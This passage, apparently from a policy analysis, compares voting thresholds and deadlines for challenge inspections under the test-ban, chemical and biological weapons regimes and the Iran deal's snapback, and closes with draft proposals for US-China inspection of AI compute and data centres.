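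A better argument for an approval vote was that test-ban inspections can be much more extensive. A team may search up to 1,000 square kilometres for up to 130 days, whereas a challenge inspection for chemical weapons lasts 84 hours unless the hosts extend it. The monitoring network also gives the council some evidence to examine before it votes. These are good reasons to ask the requesting party to justify an inspection, but not to count abstentions against the request.

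### From the request to the first day's work

Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a request for an inspection must include the estimated time and place of the event, a map of the proposed inspection area and all the data behind the suspicion. The requesting government must also report the results of any consultation, or explain why it did not consult. It then has to convince 30 governments, and Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, point out that it may be unwilling to reveal secret intelligence, and that others may not understand or trust what it does reveal.

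| Latest time after the request | What must have happened |
| --- | --- |
| 6 hours | the director-general has sent the request to the inspected party |
| 24 hours | all the treaty's parties have received it |
| 96 hours | the council has voted |
| 6 days | the team has reached the country |
| 9 days | the team has started work in the inspection area |

The director-general must immediately ask the inspected party for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The Federation of American Scientists commentary describes this requirement as a compromise with governments that wanted consultation to finish before the council considered a request. The council can use the explanation but does not have to wait for it.

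Nine days is nearly twice the maximum warning under the chemical treaty. If the request arrived on the day of the explosion, about 30% of the original xenon-133 would remain when the inspectors started work. A state that had cheated could also use the time to remove cables or hide other traces, but an underground cavity is much harder to hide than a warehouse of shells.

### The rule switches after the inspection starts

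After the council approves an inspection, the treaty provides for four more decisions about how long the inspectors stay and what they may do. The council has 72 hours for each.

| Decision | Votes needed | If too few members vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start the inspection | 30 to approve | no inspection |
| continue after the team's progress report, due within 25 days | 26 to stop | the inspection continues |
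| drill for radioactive samples | 26 to approve | no drilling |
| extend the inspection beyond 60 days, by up to 70 | 26 to approve | the inspection ends on time |
| end early, on the team's own recommendation | 34 to reject the recommendation | the inspection ends |

Under the treaty, an inspection therefore needs a vote to start, but it continues unless members vote to stop it. If 30 members approve an inspection and the other 21 want to stop it after the progress report, the opponents need 26 votes, so at least five of the original supporters must change their minds.

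Drilling again requires an approval vote, though with a lower threshold. If 30 members approved the inspection and five of them abstain on drilling, the remaining 25 votes are too few, and the team cannot drill unless other members vote in favor. This could be decisive, because drilling may be the only way to get a radioactive sample from a well-sealed explosion. The inspected party has a second chance to block the most revealing work, even after admitting the team.

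The vote that can stop an inspection from continuing also comes only after a fairly restricted first phase. According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, the protocol limits what inspectors may do during the first 25 days.

### Twenty-two members who need not vote

Six regions share the council's seats: Africa (10); North America and Western Europe (10); Latin America and the Caribbean (9); South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East (8); Eastern Europe (7); and the Middle East and South Asia (7). The three regions with the most seats have 29 between them, so even if all their members vote in favour, the requesting party needs a vote from a fourth region. The three with the fewest seats have 22, exactly enough to block an inspection.

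The requesting and inspected parties may take part in the council's discussion "without voting". The Federation of American Scientists commentary explains this provision only as a way for states without seats to be heard, but the treaty's wording makes no exception for council members. If a requesting or inspected party with a council seat also loses its vote, approval still requires 30 votes.

| Parties to the dispute with a seat | Members who can vote | Votes needed to approve | Other members needed to block |
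| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 51 | 30 | 22 |
| one | 50 | 30 | 21 |
| both | 49 | 30 | 20 |

A test-ban inspection needs thirty votes in favor, but a requesting party on the council would lose its own vote, as would every co-sponsor. A joint request could therefore leave the inspection short of the votes it needs. Under the chemical treaty, a joint request makes an inspection safer, because taking away members' votes makes it harder to stop.

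Abstentions raise the share of the remaining members who must vote yes. If all 51 members vote, 59% must say yes. If 16 abstain, the requesting party needs 30 of the remaining 35, or 86%.

A request for an inspection can still realistically win thirty votes when the accused state has few allies. In November 2016, 28 of the 41 members of the chemical weapons council voted to condemn Syria and order inspections there. The same share of a 51-member council would be about 35 votes, more than the 30 needed for a test-ban inspection. If China or the United States were accused, many more members would probably abstain.

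### The same request under both rules

Suppose one government accuses another of a secret violation, and neither has a seat on the relevant council. Twenty members want an inspection, 15 oppose it and the rest abstain.

| | Test-ban council | Chemical weapons council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 51 | 41 |
| For the inspection | 20 | 20 |
| Against | 15 | 15 |
| Abstaining | 16 | 6 |
| Votes needed | 30 to approve | 31 to refuse |
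| Result | no inspection | the inspection goes ahead |

On the test-ban council, the requesting party has 96 hours to win over ten of the 16 abstainers, while the accused government only needs them to keep abstaining. To block an inspection on the chemical weapons council, the accused government must win over all six abstainers and ten of the inspection's supporters within 12 hours.

The councils' different sizes do not explain the result. If the test-ban council used the chemical treaty's three-quarters refusal vote, stopping the inspection would take 39 votes, and the 15 opponents would fall far short. If the chemical weapons council required the same share of votes for approval as the test-ban council, an inspection would need 25 votes, and its 20 supporters would lose.

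### Rehearsals in the field

The treaty is not in force, so nobody has made a real request for an inspection. The only practical evidence comes from exercises by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), whose provisional staff in Vienna already run the monitoring network. It held its first large field exercise in 2008 at the former Soviet test site of Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, and its second in Jordan in 2014. The Kazakh site had the advantage of real damage from past nuclear tests, while the organisers had to simulate the evidence in Jordan because nobody had tested a nuclear weapon there.

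The third exercise was originally due in Sri Lanka in 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*. Namibia later became the host, and the CTBTO (2025) set the dates for 10 October to 20 November 2026. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) reported that the exercise involved about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. Inspectors had to establish whether a suspected nuclear test, invented for the exercise, had taken place. The planned search area in the coastal Erongo region was up to 1,000 square kilometres, the treaty's limit, according to the CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*.

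Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024) describes a smaller rehearsal in Hungary in 2024, in which forty people played the inspectors. They had three weeks to search 382 square kilometres of hills, almost ten square kilometres each. The treaty normally limits a team to forty, so in a search area as large as the one in Namibia, each inspector would have to cover 25 square kilometres. A team therefore has to narrow its search quickly, using aftershocks, air samples and flights over the area.

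These exercises can show whether the instruments work together and the inspectors can use them in difficult terrain. They are a much weaker test of the six-day deadline, because the CTBTO had almost a year to prepare after confirming Namibia as host, and some of the equipment went by sea. The hosts had also volunteered, so even if someone plays an obstructive official, the real government has already agreed to let everyone in.

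An exercise can't test how countries would vote on a real inspection, because a diplomat risks nothing by voting to inspect an imaginary country. In a real case, the accused country could be an ally or a major trading partner. Diplomats could still rehearse the procedure, as the chemical weapons organisation has done with a special session of its council.

### The accusation against China

In late 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests and said he had ordered American testing "on an equal basis", according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Both countries denied the charge. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state, claimed at the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test,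 Preparations*). GMA Network quoted him as saying that China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", which means muffling the seismic signal, for example by setting off the explosion in a large cavern.

Another American official said a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion from Lop Nor, China's old test site, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. The CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Its head, Robert Floyd, said this data alone was not enough to determine their cause. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) sets out three possibilities: an explosion too small for the network to detect, one that its analysts missed, or no explosion at all.

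An inspection might help decide between them. The CTBTO says its network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Chalmers and Wingo cite an American scientific assessment that an on-site inspection would very probably find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tons. Inspections could therefore be especially useful for explosions between these two sizes, and DiNanno accused China of preparing tests in the "hundreds of tons".

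But there is no council yet to receive a request, because the treaty is not in force. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), nine ratifications were still missing in September 2026: those of the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt and North Korea. China got the voting threshold raised in 1996 and signed the treaty, but never ratified it. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

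Even with the treaty in force, Washington might have struggled to find 30 votes with such ambiguous seismic data. It would also have had trouble defining the inspection area. The CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart, while the treaty allows an area no more than 50 kilometres across. Washington would have had to choose one location or request two inspections, and China would not have had to accept both at once. However, the location estimates for such small events could be highly inaccurate.

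By the time of the accusation, the short-lived gases would also have been gone for years. Inspectors would have had to look for an underground cavity or lasting radioactivity, perhaps by drilling, which needs another vote. The United States is meanwhile improving its own detection methods. On 30 September 2026 it set off an underground chemical explosion to help it recognise small nuclear ones, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

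### North Korea and the special inspection of 1993

The International Atomic Energy Agency can ask for an inspection without a request from a rival government. Its agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons allow special inspections when ordinary ones do not provide enough information. The agency's director-general asks the state for access. If the state refuses, the agency's 35-member board can call on it to comply, but inspectors still cannot enter without the state's cooperation. The board normally decides by a majority of those voting, so abstentions do not count against a demand.

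In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion. Inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that might hold waste from the separation. On 9 February 1993 the director-general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme.

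On 25 February, after seeing the satellite photographs, the board agreed by consensus to call on North Korea to admit the inspectors within a month. North Korea, which had no seat on the board, announced on 12 March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to find North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and refer the case to the UN Security Council. China and Libya voted against.

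The Security Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. China, which had a veto there, abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, and a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production but postponed a full investigation of its past nuclear activities. The agreement collapsed in 2002–03, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The agency never got its special inspection of the two sites.

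The board reached agreement sixteen days after Blix's request, and a comparable majority would easily have met the test-ban treaty's threshold, so voting was not the obstacle. In the deterrence formula from the discussion of Dresher's game, the chance of winning the vote was close to one, but the chance of finding anything at the two sites was zero because the inspectors could not enter. The demand still forced North Korea to refuse openly, and the board treated that refusal as grounds for a finding against the country.

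### A mixed rule for biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned germ weapons but created no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a compromise text that combined the two voting rules. Broadly, an investigation of an alleged attack would go ahead unless the council voted to stop it, while an inspection of a suspected laboratory or factory would need the council's approval.

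This distinction had a practical basis. After an attack, investigators need to reach patients and collect samples quickly, and the attacked country will often want them there. Inspecting a drug company, however, could expose valuable research. Because the same equipment can make a vaccine or grow a weapon, even full access might not show what the owner intended. A laboratory could also destroy an incriminating culture long before inspectors arrived.

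On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that further changes would not save it. The United States argued that the protocol would fail to catch cheats and would endanger commercial secrets and American biological defence work. It also feared weaker controls on exports of sensitive equipment. The first objection was serious, since a weapons programme could fit into a small building that its government had never declared. But American negotiators had also pushed for tighter limits on inspections during the talks, which made cheating harder to detect.

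Many other governments still wanted to finish the text, though China, Iran and several others had their own objections, especially to export controls. The negotiating group worked by consensus, so the American refusal was enough to block the text. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the convention's review conference adjourned for a year without agreeing on a final document.

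## Iran: five votes out of eight, and sanctions that return unless a vote stops them

When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had its board's support but could not get into the two sites. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a deadline for such disputes. If Iran and the agency could not agree on access to a suspected site, a commission of eight members could decide by five votes what Iran had to do, and Iran then had three days to do it. The deal also let UN sanctions return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use a veto to stop their return.

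Iran made the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It accepted limits on enriching uranium, a process that makes fuel for power stations and, taken much further, material for bombs. In return, the others lifted their nuclear sanctions.

### From a suspicion to day 24

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and reproduces it in full. The access procedure in the deal's first annex was to apply for 15 years to places that Iran had not declared to the agency. The agency first had to tell Iran why it was concerned and ask for an explanation. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the agency could request access in writing, which started the procedure's time limit.

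| Days after the access request | What must have happened |
| --- | --- |
| 14 | Iran and the agency have agreed on access or on another way to settle the concern |
| 21 | failing that, the members of the Joint Commission have consulted and, if necessary, voted |
| 24 | Iran has done what was necessary |

Only the agency could start this procedure. A government with suspicions had to persuade the agency to act, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention it could have demanded an inspection itself. An analysis from the Israeli think tank INSS concluded that the agency, Iran or the other powers could each derail a request, so a government that wanted an inspection needed some leverage over all of them.

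Supporters and critics also disagreed about what the vote could achieve. In *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that supported the deal, called the commission's decisions binding and argued that no other international agreement gave the agency a similar way to force access. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) noted that the commission would only "advise" on the "necessary means" of answering the agency's concerns. The deal's text partly supports both readings. The commission advised, but Iran "would implement the necessary means" within three days. Those means could fall short of letting inspectors in.

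This was an approval vote, so if fewer than five members agreed, the commission gave no advice and Iran had nothing to carry out. A government that thought Iran was breaking the deal could still start the separate process that led back to sanctions, and this threat probably mattered more to Iran than the vote.

### Who had five votes

Under the deal's *Annex IV*, published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, the Joint Commission normally decided by consensus, but access disputes needed only five votes. Each of the eight participants, including Iran, had one vote. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could therefore reach five without Russia, China or Iran, but only if all of them agreed.

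The United States left the deal in May 2018. The threshold stayed at five.

| | Participants | Western votes | Votes needed | Blocking group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the US left | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| After the US left | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

After the United States left, the four remaining Western participants needed Russia or China to reach five votes, and Iran, Russia and China together had just enough votes to block a decision. The United States presumably didn't expect to leave when the threshold was set. If the drafters had written "a majority of the participants" instead of "five", the threshold would have fallen to four, and the Western participants could still have won a vote on their own.

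There is no public record of the commission ever voting on access, although its work was confidential. The agency could also seek access under the Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors wider access, often at a day's notice. Iran had agreed to apply the protocol provisionally as part of the deal, but in early 2020 it refused requests under the protocol to visit two undeclared sites. The agency took the matter to its own board, which voted 25 to 2 in June, with 7 abstentions, to call on Iran to cooperate. Russia and China voted against, so the Western members of the Joint Commission would probably have failed to find a fifth vote there. Iran let the inspectors in that August and September, more than six months after the requests.

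### What Iran could have removed

The 24-day period was one of the main American objections to the deal in 2015. In a letter in The Washington Times (2015), a critic argued that the delay could be much longer, because the 24 days began only after the agency had asked for an explanation and found it unsatisfactory, and that first stage had no time limit. That is a fair reading of the text, although the agency could decide when to end the first stage.

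Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and a nuclear physicist, argued that 24 days was not enough time for Iran to remove the traces of uranium work from a site. Uranium dust gets into cracks, drains and ventilation ducts, and it stays radioactive for billions of years, unlike the short-lived gases from a nuclear test. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory can identify single particles and measure how enriched they are.

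Iran's record supports Moniz on this point. For months in 2003, Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran while it renovated the building. When inspectors were later able to take samples, they still found particles of enriched uranium. In 2018 Iran emptied a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, and inspectors found traces of processed uranium in samples they took there the following February.

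Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the agency, and David Albright, a physicist who follows nuclear programmes, were more worried about small sites and work that needs no uranium. A team can design a weapon on computers, test explosives with a substitute metal or assemble centrifuges that have never held uranium, and then truck everything away. Satellites had recorded demolition and earth-moving at the Parchin military base since 2012. The samples the agency obtained there in 2015 contained only two particles of man-made uranium, too few to establish what had happened.

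So 24 days was probably short enough to catch secret enrichment but too long to catch much of the work on a bomb's other parts. Even for enrichment, particles on a wall would show that uranium had been in the building but not where it had gone. Satellites could watch for departing trucks, but only if someone already suspected the site.

### A veto in reverse

Punishing a violator through the United Nations normally takes a Security Council resolution, which needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto. The 2015 deal instead required a resolution, under the same voting rule, to stop sanctions from returning.

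A participant that believed Iran was seriously breaking its commitments first had to use the deal's dispute procedure. The Joint Commission had 15 days, foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board could take another 15, and the commission then had five more. If the complaint was still unresolved, the participant could notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions. If the Council didn't pass one, six older resolutions came back into force. Britain, France or the United States could therefore restore the sanctions alone by notifying the Council and then vetoing the resolution. Members who abstained or stayed away also made the resolution harder to pass.

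Under the resolution, a participant could start this process, known as snapback, if it believed Iran had committed a significant violation, and no finding of guilt was required. But using snapback was likely to end the deal, since Iran had declared that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. A refusal to open one building would hardly justify ending the deal, and the resolution offered no smaller penalty.

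This helps explain why the Europeans waited so long. In January 2020 Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute procedure over Iran's breaches of the enrichment limits, but on 4 February they extended the discussions indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. That August the United States tried to restore the sanctions itself, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant even though it had left the deal more than two years earlier. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected this argument, and the Council took no action.

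### The sanctions return

The snapback option was due to expire on 18 October 2025. On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany triggered it by notifying the Council. They offered to delay the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, four members voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later the Council also rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the relief for six months, UN News reported in *Resolution to avoid ‘snapback’ of UN sanctions on Iran fails* (2025). The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 28 September (the evening of the 27th in New York).

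The resolution to continue sanctions relief fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto. But the outcome still depended on the Council voting on whether to continue relief rather than whether to impose sanctions. If the nine members that opposed relief had proposed new sanctions under the ordinary rule, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed the proposal.

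Russia and China argued that the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not completed its dispute procedure. They hold that all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, according to the *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* from Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council. The Europeans considered the procedure they had opened in 2020 sufficient. Britain's delegate told the Council in March 2026 that the process had followed Resolution 2231 in full, according to a United Nations transcript.

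The European position is stronger on the resolution's wording, which depends on the complaining state's belief and sets a strict 30-day limit. It is weaker on the unfinished dispute procedure, because the deal required a complaint to describe good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure. Basu Sharma (2026), in *Security Council divisions deepen over 1737 Committee and the snapback dispute*, describes the failed vote as the legal basis of the Western case. Western governments have sometimes overstated what that vote did. In their September 2026 statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, published by the UK government, they said the Council had "decided to reinstate" the six resolutions. The Council had decided in 2015 that the resolutions would return if it failed to act.

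### Sanctions without monitors

The reversed veto did not extend to the committee and expert panel that were supposed to monitor the sanctions. The committee approves its reports by consensus, so Russia and China can block them. In April 2026 the two countries rejected all eight people UN staff had proposed for the panel. The dispute also kept the Council from agreeing on chairs for its committees, so the country holding the monthly presidency had to act as caretaker, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

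Russia and China could not stop the Council from discussing the committee's work. On 12 March 2026, Russia forced a vote on whether to hold that discussion. Eleven members voted to go ahead, two voted against and two abstained. The meeting took place because permanent members have no veto on procedural questions. On 17 September, the United States proposed extending the panel's mandate for a year. The count was again 11 to 2 with two abstentions, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), but the proposal failed because the veto applied to this vote.

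Most Council members consider the sanctions still in force, Gulf News reported in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. But no UN panel is checking whether anyone breaks them, and Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, do not accept that they are in force. The reversed veto made it much easier to impose the penalty, P in the deterrence formula from the discussion of Dresher's game, but it could not make Russia and China help enforce it.

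### What inspectors could see

Most inspections under the deal needed no vote. Iran agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors and to let the agency install instruments that measured enrichment continuously. Inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant at Natanz every day. The agency would also monitor the production of important centrifuge parts for 20 years and Iran's supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25.

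Inspectors kept these rights for almost three years after the United States withdrew from the deal. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 but left most of the inspections in place until February 2021, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, under a law its parliament had passed after a leading nuclear scientist was killed. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras, and in September 2023 it barred several of the most experienced inspectors.

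| Period | Enrichment plants | Centrifuge workshops | Undeclared sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 to February 2021 | frequent inspections and continuous measurement | monitoring | access on request, sometimes after long delays |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | regular inspections | no verification | no access under the Additional Protocol |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | no access | no verification | no access |
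| since 28 February 2026 | no access | no verification | no access |

On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped inspections when the attacks began and, for their safety, withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

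On 9 September, during the 30-day countdown to sanctions, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. In a statement to the board on 19 November, the agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had returned that autumn to many of the facilities that the strikes had missed (IAEA (2025)). The next day the board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

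American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its inspections again. It inspected the Bushehr nuclear power plant from 1 to 3 June, but had no access to any other declared nuclear facility in the preceding three months. It also did not know the exact location of a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. In late June, after the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections were expected to resume. The bombed sites stayed closed, and in September the board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

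In November, Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The agency still could not account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% typical of weapons. If enriched further, this would be enough for up to ten bombs. Satellite images showed no sign of rebuilding, and Grossi had told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities, according to *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026).

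### Voting rules and other causes

Snapback is the one result here that clearly came from a voting rule. Under an ordinary vote, Russia or China would have stopped the sanctions from returning. The countdown may also have helped bring about the Cairo agreement, which Iran signed 12 days after the European notification. But once the sanctions were back, the Europeans could no longer offer to call them off in exchange for access.

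The five-vote rule had much less visible effect. The Western participants lost their majority when the United States left, but inspections continued for years under rights that did not depend on the commission. Even with five votes, they could not have made Iran keep its side of the deal in 2021, after its parliament ordered the cutbacks.

The largest losses of access followed decisions that no commission voted on: Iran's cutbacks of 2021, the strikes of 2025 and 2026, and Iran's refusal to reopen the sites. Governments disagree about how to divide the blame for that refusal. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was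 definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected the request was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked.

That fear fits Coe and Vaynman's account of why states refuse inspectors, since an enemy could use a report on the damage to decide what to bomb again. But it is a better reason for closing the bombed sites than for closing the others. The agency lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes did not affect, and in June 2026 inspectors visited only three of them, the units at Bushehr. Iran answers that inspections did not protect the plants that were bombed. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, pointed out on 29 November that those plants had all been under the agency's supervision, and said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections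 without condemning strikes* (2026). The Western governments reply that Iran's inspection agreement stays in force whatever happens, and that the agency sees no technical reason to keep its inspectors away.

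## Proposed inspection of AI computing between the United States and China

The United States and China have no agreement that limits AI, and neither admits the other's inspectors to its data centres. Researchers have drafted agreements that would require such inspections, borrowing councils, deadlines and inspection quotas from the chemical and nuclear treaties. Most of the drafts focus on compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. Compute is easier to count than software or ideas because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, which only a few companies can make.

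### What inspectors would check

Inspectors would need to know how many chips a country has, where they are and what they are doing, and counting them is the simplest part. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect and can increasingly share a single training run.

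A chip could also help prove its location by replying to signals from servers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. The weak point is the private key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

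Finding out what chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs). It would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would take about two years to reach the training limit, while 10,000 at half speed would take just over two days.

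One way to check a declared data centre is to account for all its computing time. The operator keeps a register of jobs, and inspectors rerun a sample of them on computers that both sides trust. They then check whether the chips had enough unexplained time for a forbidden training run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors cannot account for 3% of them, the missing 216,000 chip-hours would allow almost 4 × 10²³ operations at half the chips' peak speed, and three such months would be enough for a run above the limit.

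*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence that could back one another up. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors for things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around the equipment until engineers have done much more work on it. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

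Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion, but add that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Relying on inspections also makes the agreement depend heavily on whether inspectors can get in. Technical studies often do not address that problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, distinguishes an agreement's technical mechanisms from the institution that enforces it, and examines only the mechanisms.

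### A majority in one draft, a veto in the other

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building an AI far more capable than people would lead to human extinction. The draft treaty published with the book would create an international agency under a 15-member council. The November 2025 version by Scher and colleagues shares much of that draft's wording but has a very different council.

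| | Draft published with the book | November 2025 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council | the UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected members | the United States and China at first |
| To approve a challenge inspection | a majority | consensus |
| Blocking group | 8 | 1 |
| Access to the site | within 24 hours | within 24 hours |
| Inspectors | both parties must approve them | both parties must approve them |
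| Yearly limit in one party's territory | 20, unless a majority changes it | 20, unless the council changes it by consensus |

The 15-member council would have to vote to approve an inspection, so abstentions would help the inspected party. The draft's voting articles do not stop the two parties to a dispute from voting. If the United States wanted to inspect a Chinese site, it would have its own vote and need seven more from the 13 members not party to the dispute. If six of those 13 abstained to stay out of it, the other seven would all have to vote in favour.

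The inspected party could also have more than 24 hours' warning, because the 24-hour deadline starts when the agency calls for the inspection and the draft sets no time limit for the council to consider a request. On matters of substance, the council is supposed to seek consensus for 24 hours before it votes. If that applies to inspections, the warning could be two days or more. Two days would still be much less than the five possible under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site during the final 24 hours, but that would not stop anyone from sending data out over a cable.

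The inspected party could use its power to approve inspectors as a second veto. Under both drafts, it must approve the team, and the agency or its equivalent keeps lists of approved inspectors. If, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each government must clear people in advance and cannot withdraw its approval after receiving notice of an inspection, the rule does little harm. If a government can object to individuals after a request, it can lose an eight-to-seven vote and still block the inspection by rejecting every inspector. The drafts do not specify which of these applies. They also require approval from the party that requested the inspection, but there may be no such party when the council proposes an inspection based on its own staff's analysis.

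The annual limit has a similar gap, because the drafts cap inspections of each country at twenty but do not divide them among the governments that might want them. A government friendly to the inspected country could therefore use up the quota by requesting harmless inspections, although the council would have to approve them.

In the November version, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that these two countries matter most to AI development and that fewer members can act faster. Each country would also run its own verification effort and receive all the information that the agreement's technical staff collected. This arrangement resembles the one for American and Soviet missiles, under which inspectors had the right to visit declared sites but needed the host's consent to go anywhere else.

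Scher and colleagues use the opposite default for training, requiring written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any run above 10²² FLOP. Either could refuse, so a disagreement would stop a declared training run, but it would also stop an inspection of a suspected secret one. The rule would therefore be stricter for companies that report their training than for those that hide it.

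A deadlock over an inspection could become dangerous. The council would also need consensus to find a violation, so the accused country could block that too. But a country with "credible evidence" of a serious violation could take "protective actions" without a vote, including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. The draft treats these as a last resort, to be used after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council except in emergencies. Even so, a veto could block an inspection, the mildest way to settle a suspicion, while each government could still decide on its own to launch an attack. The majority rule is better in this respect, but neither government seems likely to let eight other countries decide who enters its laboratories.

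### Inspectors inside the companies

On 5 August 2026, eight days after more than a thousand employees of AI companies called for international work on pacing AI development, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety published *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026). The paper proposes a simpler arrangement, "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies.

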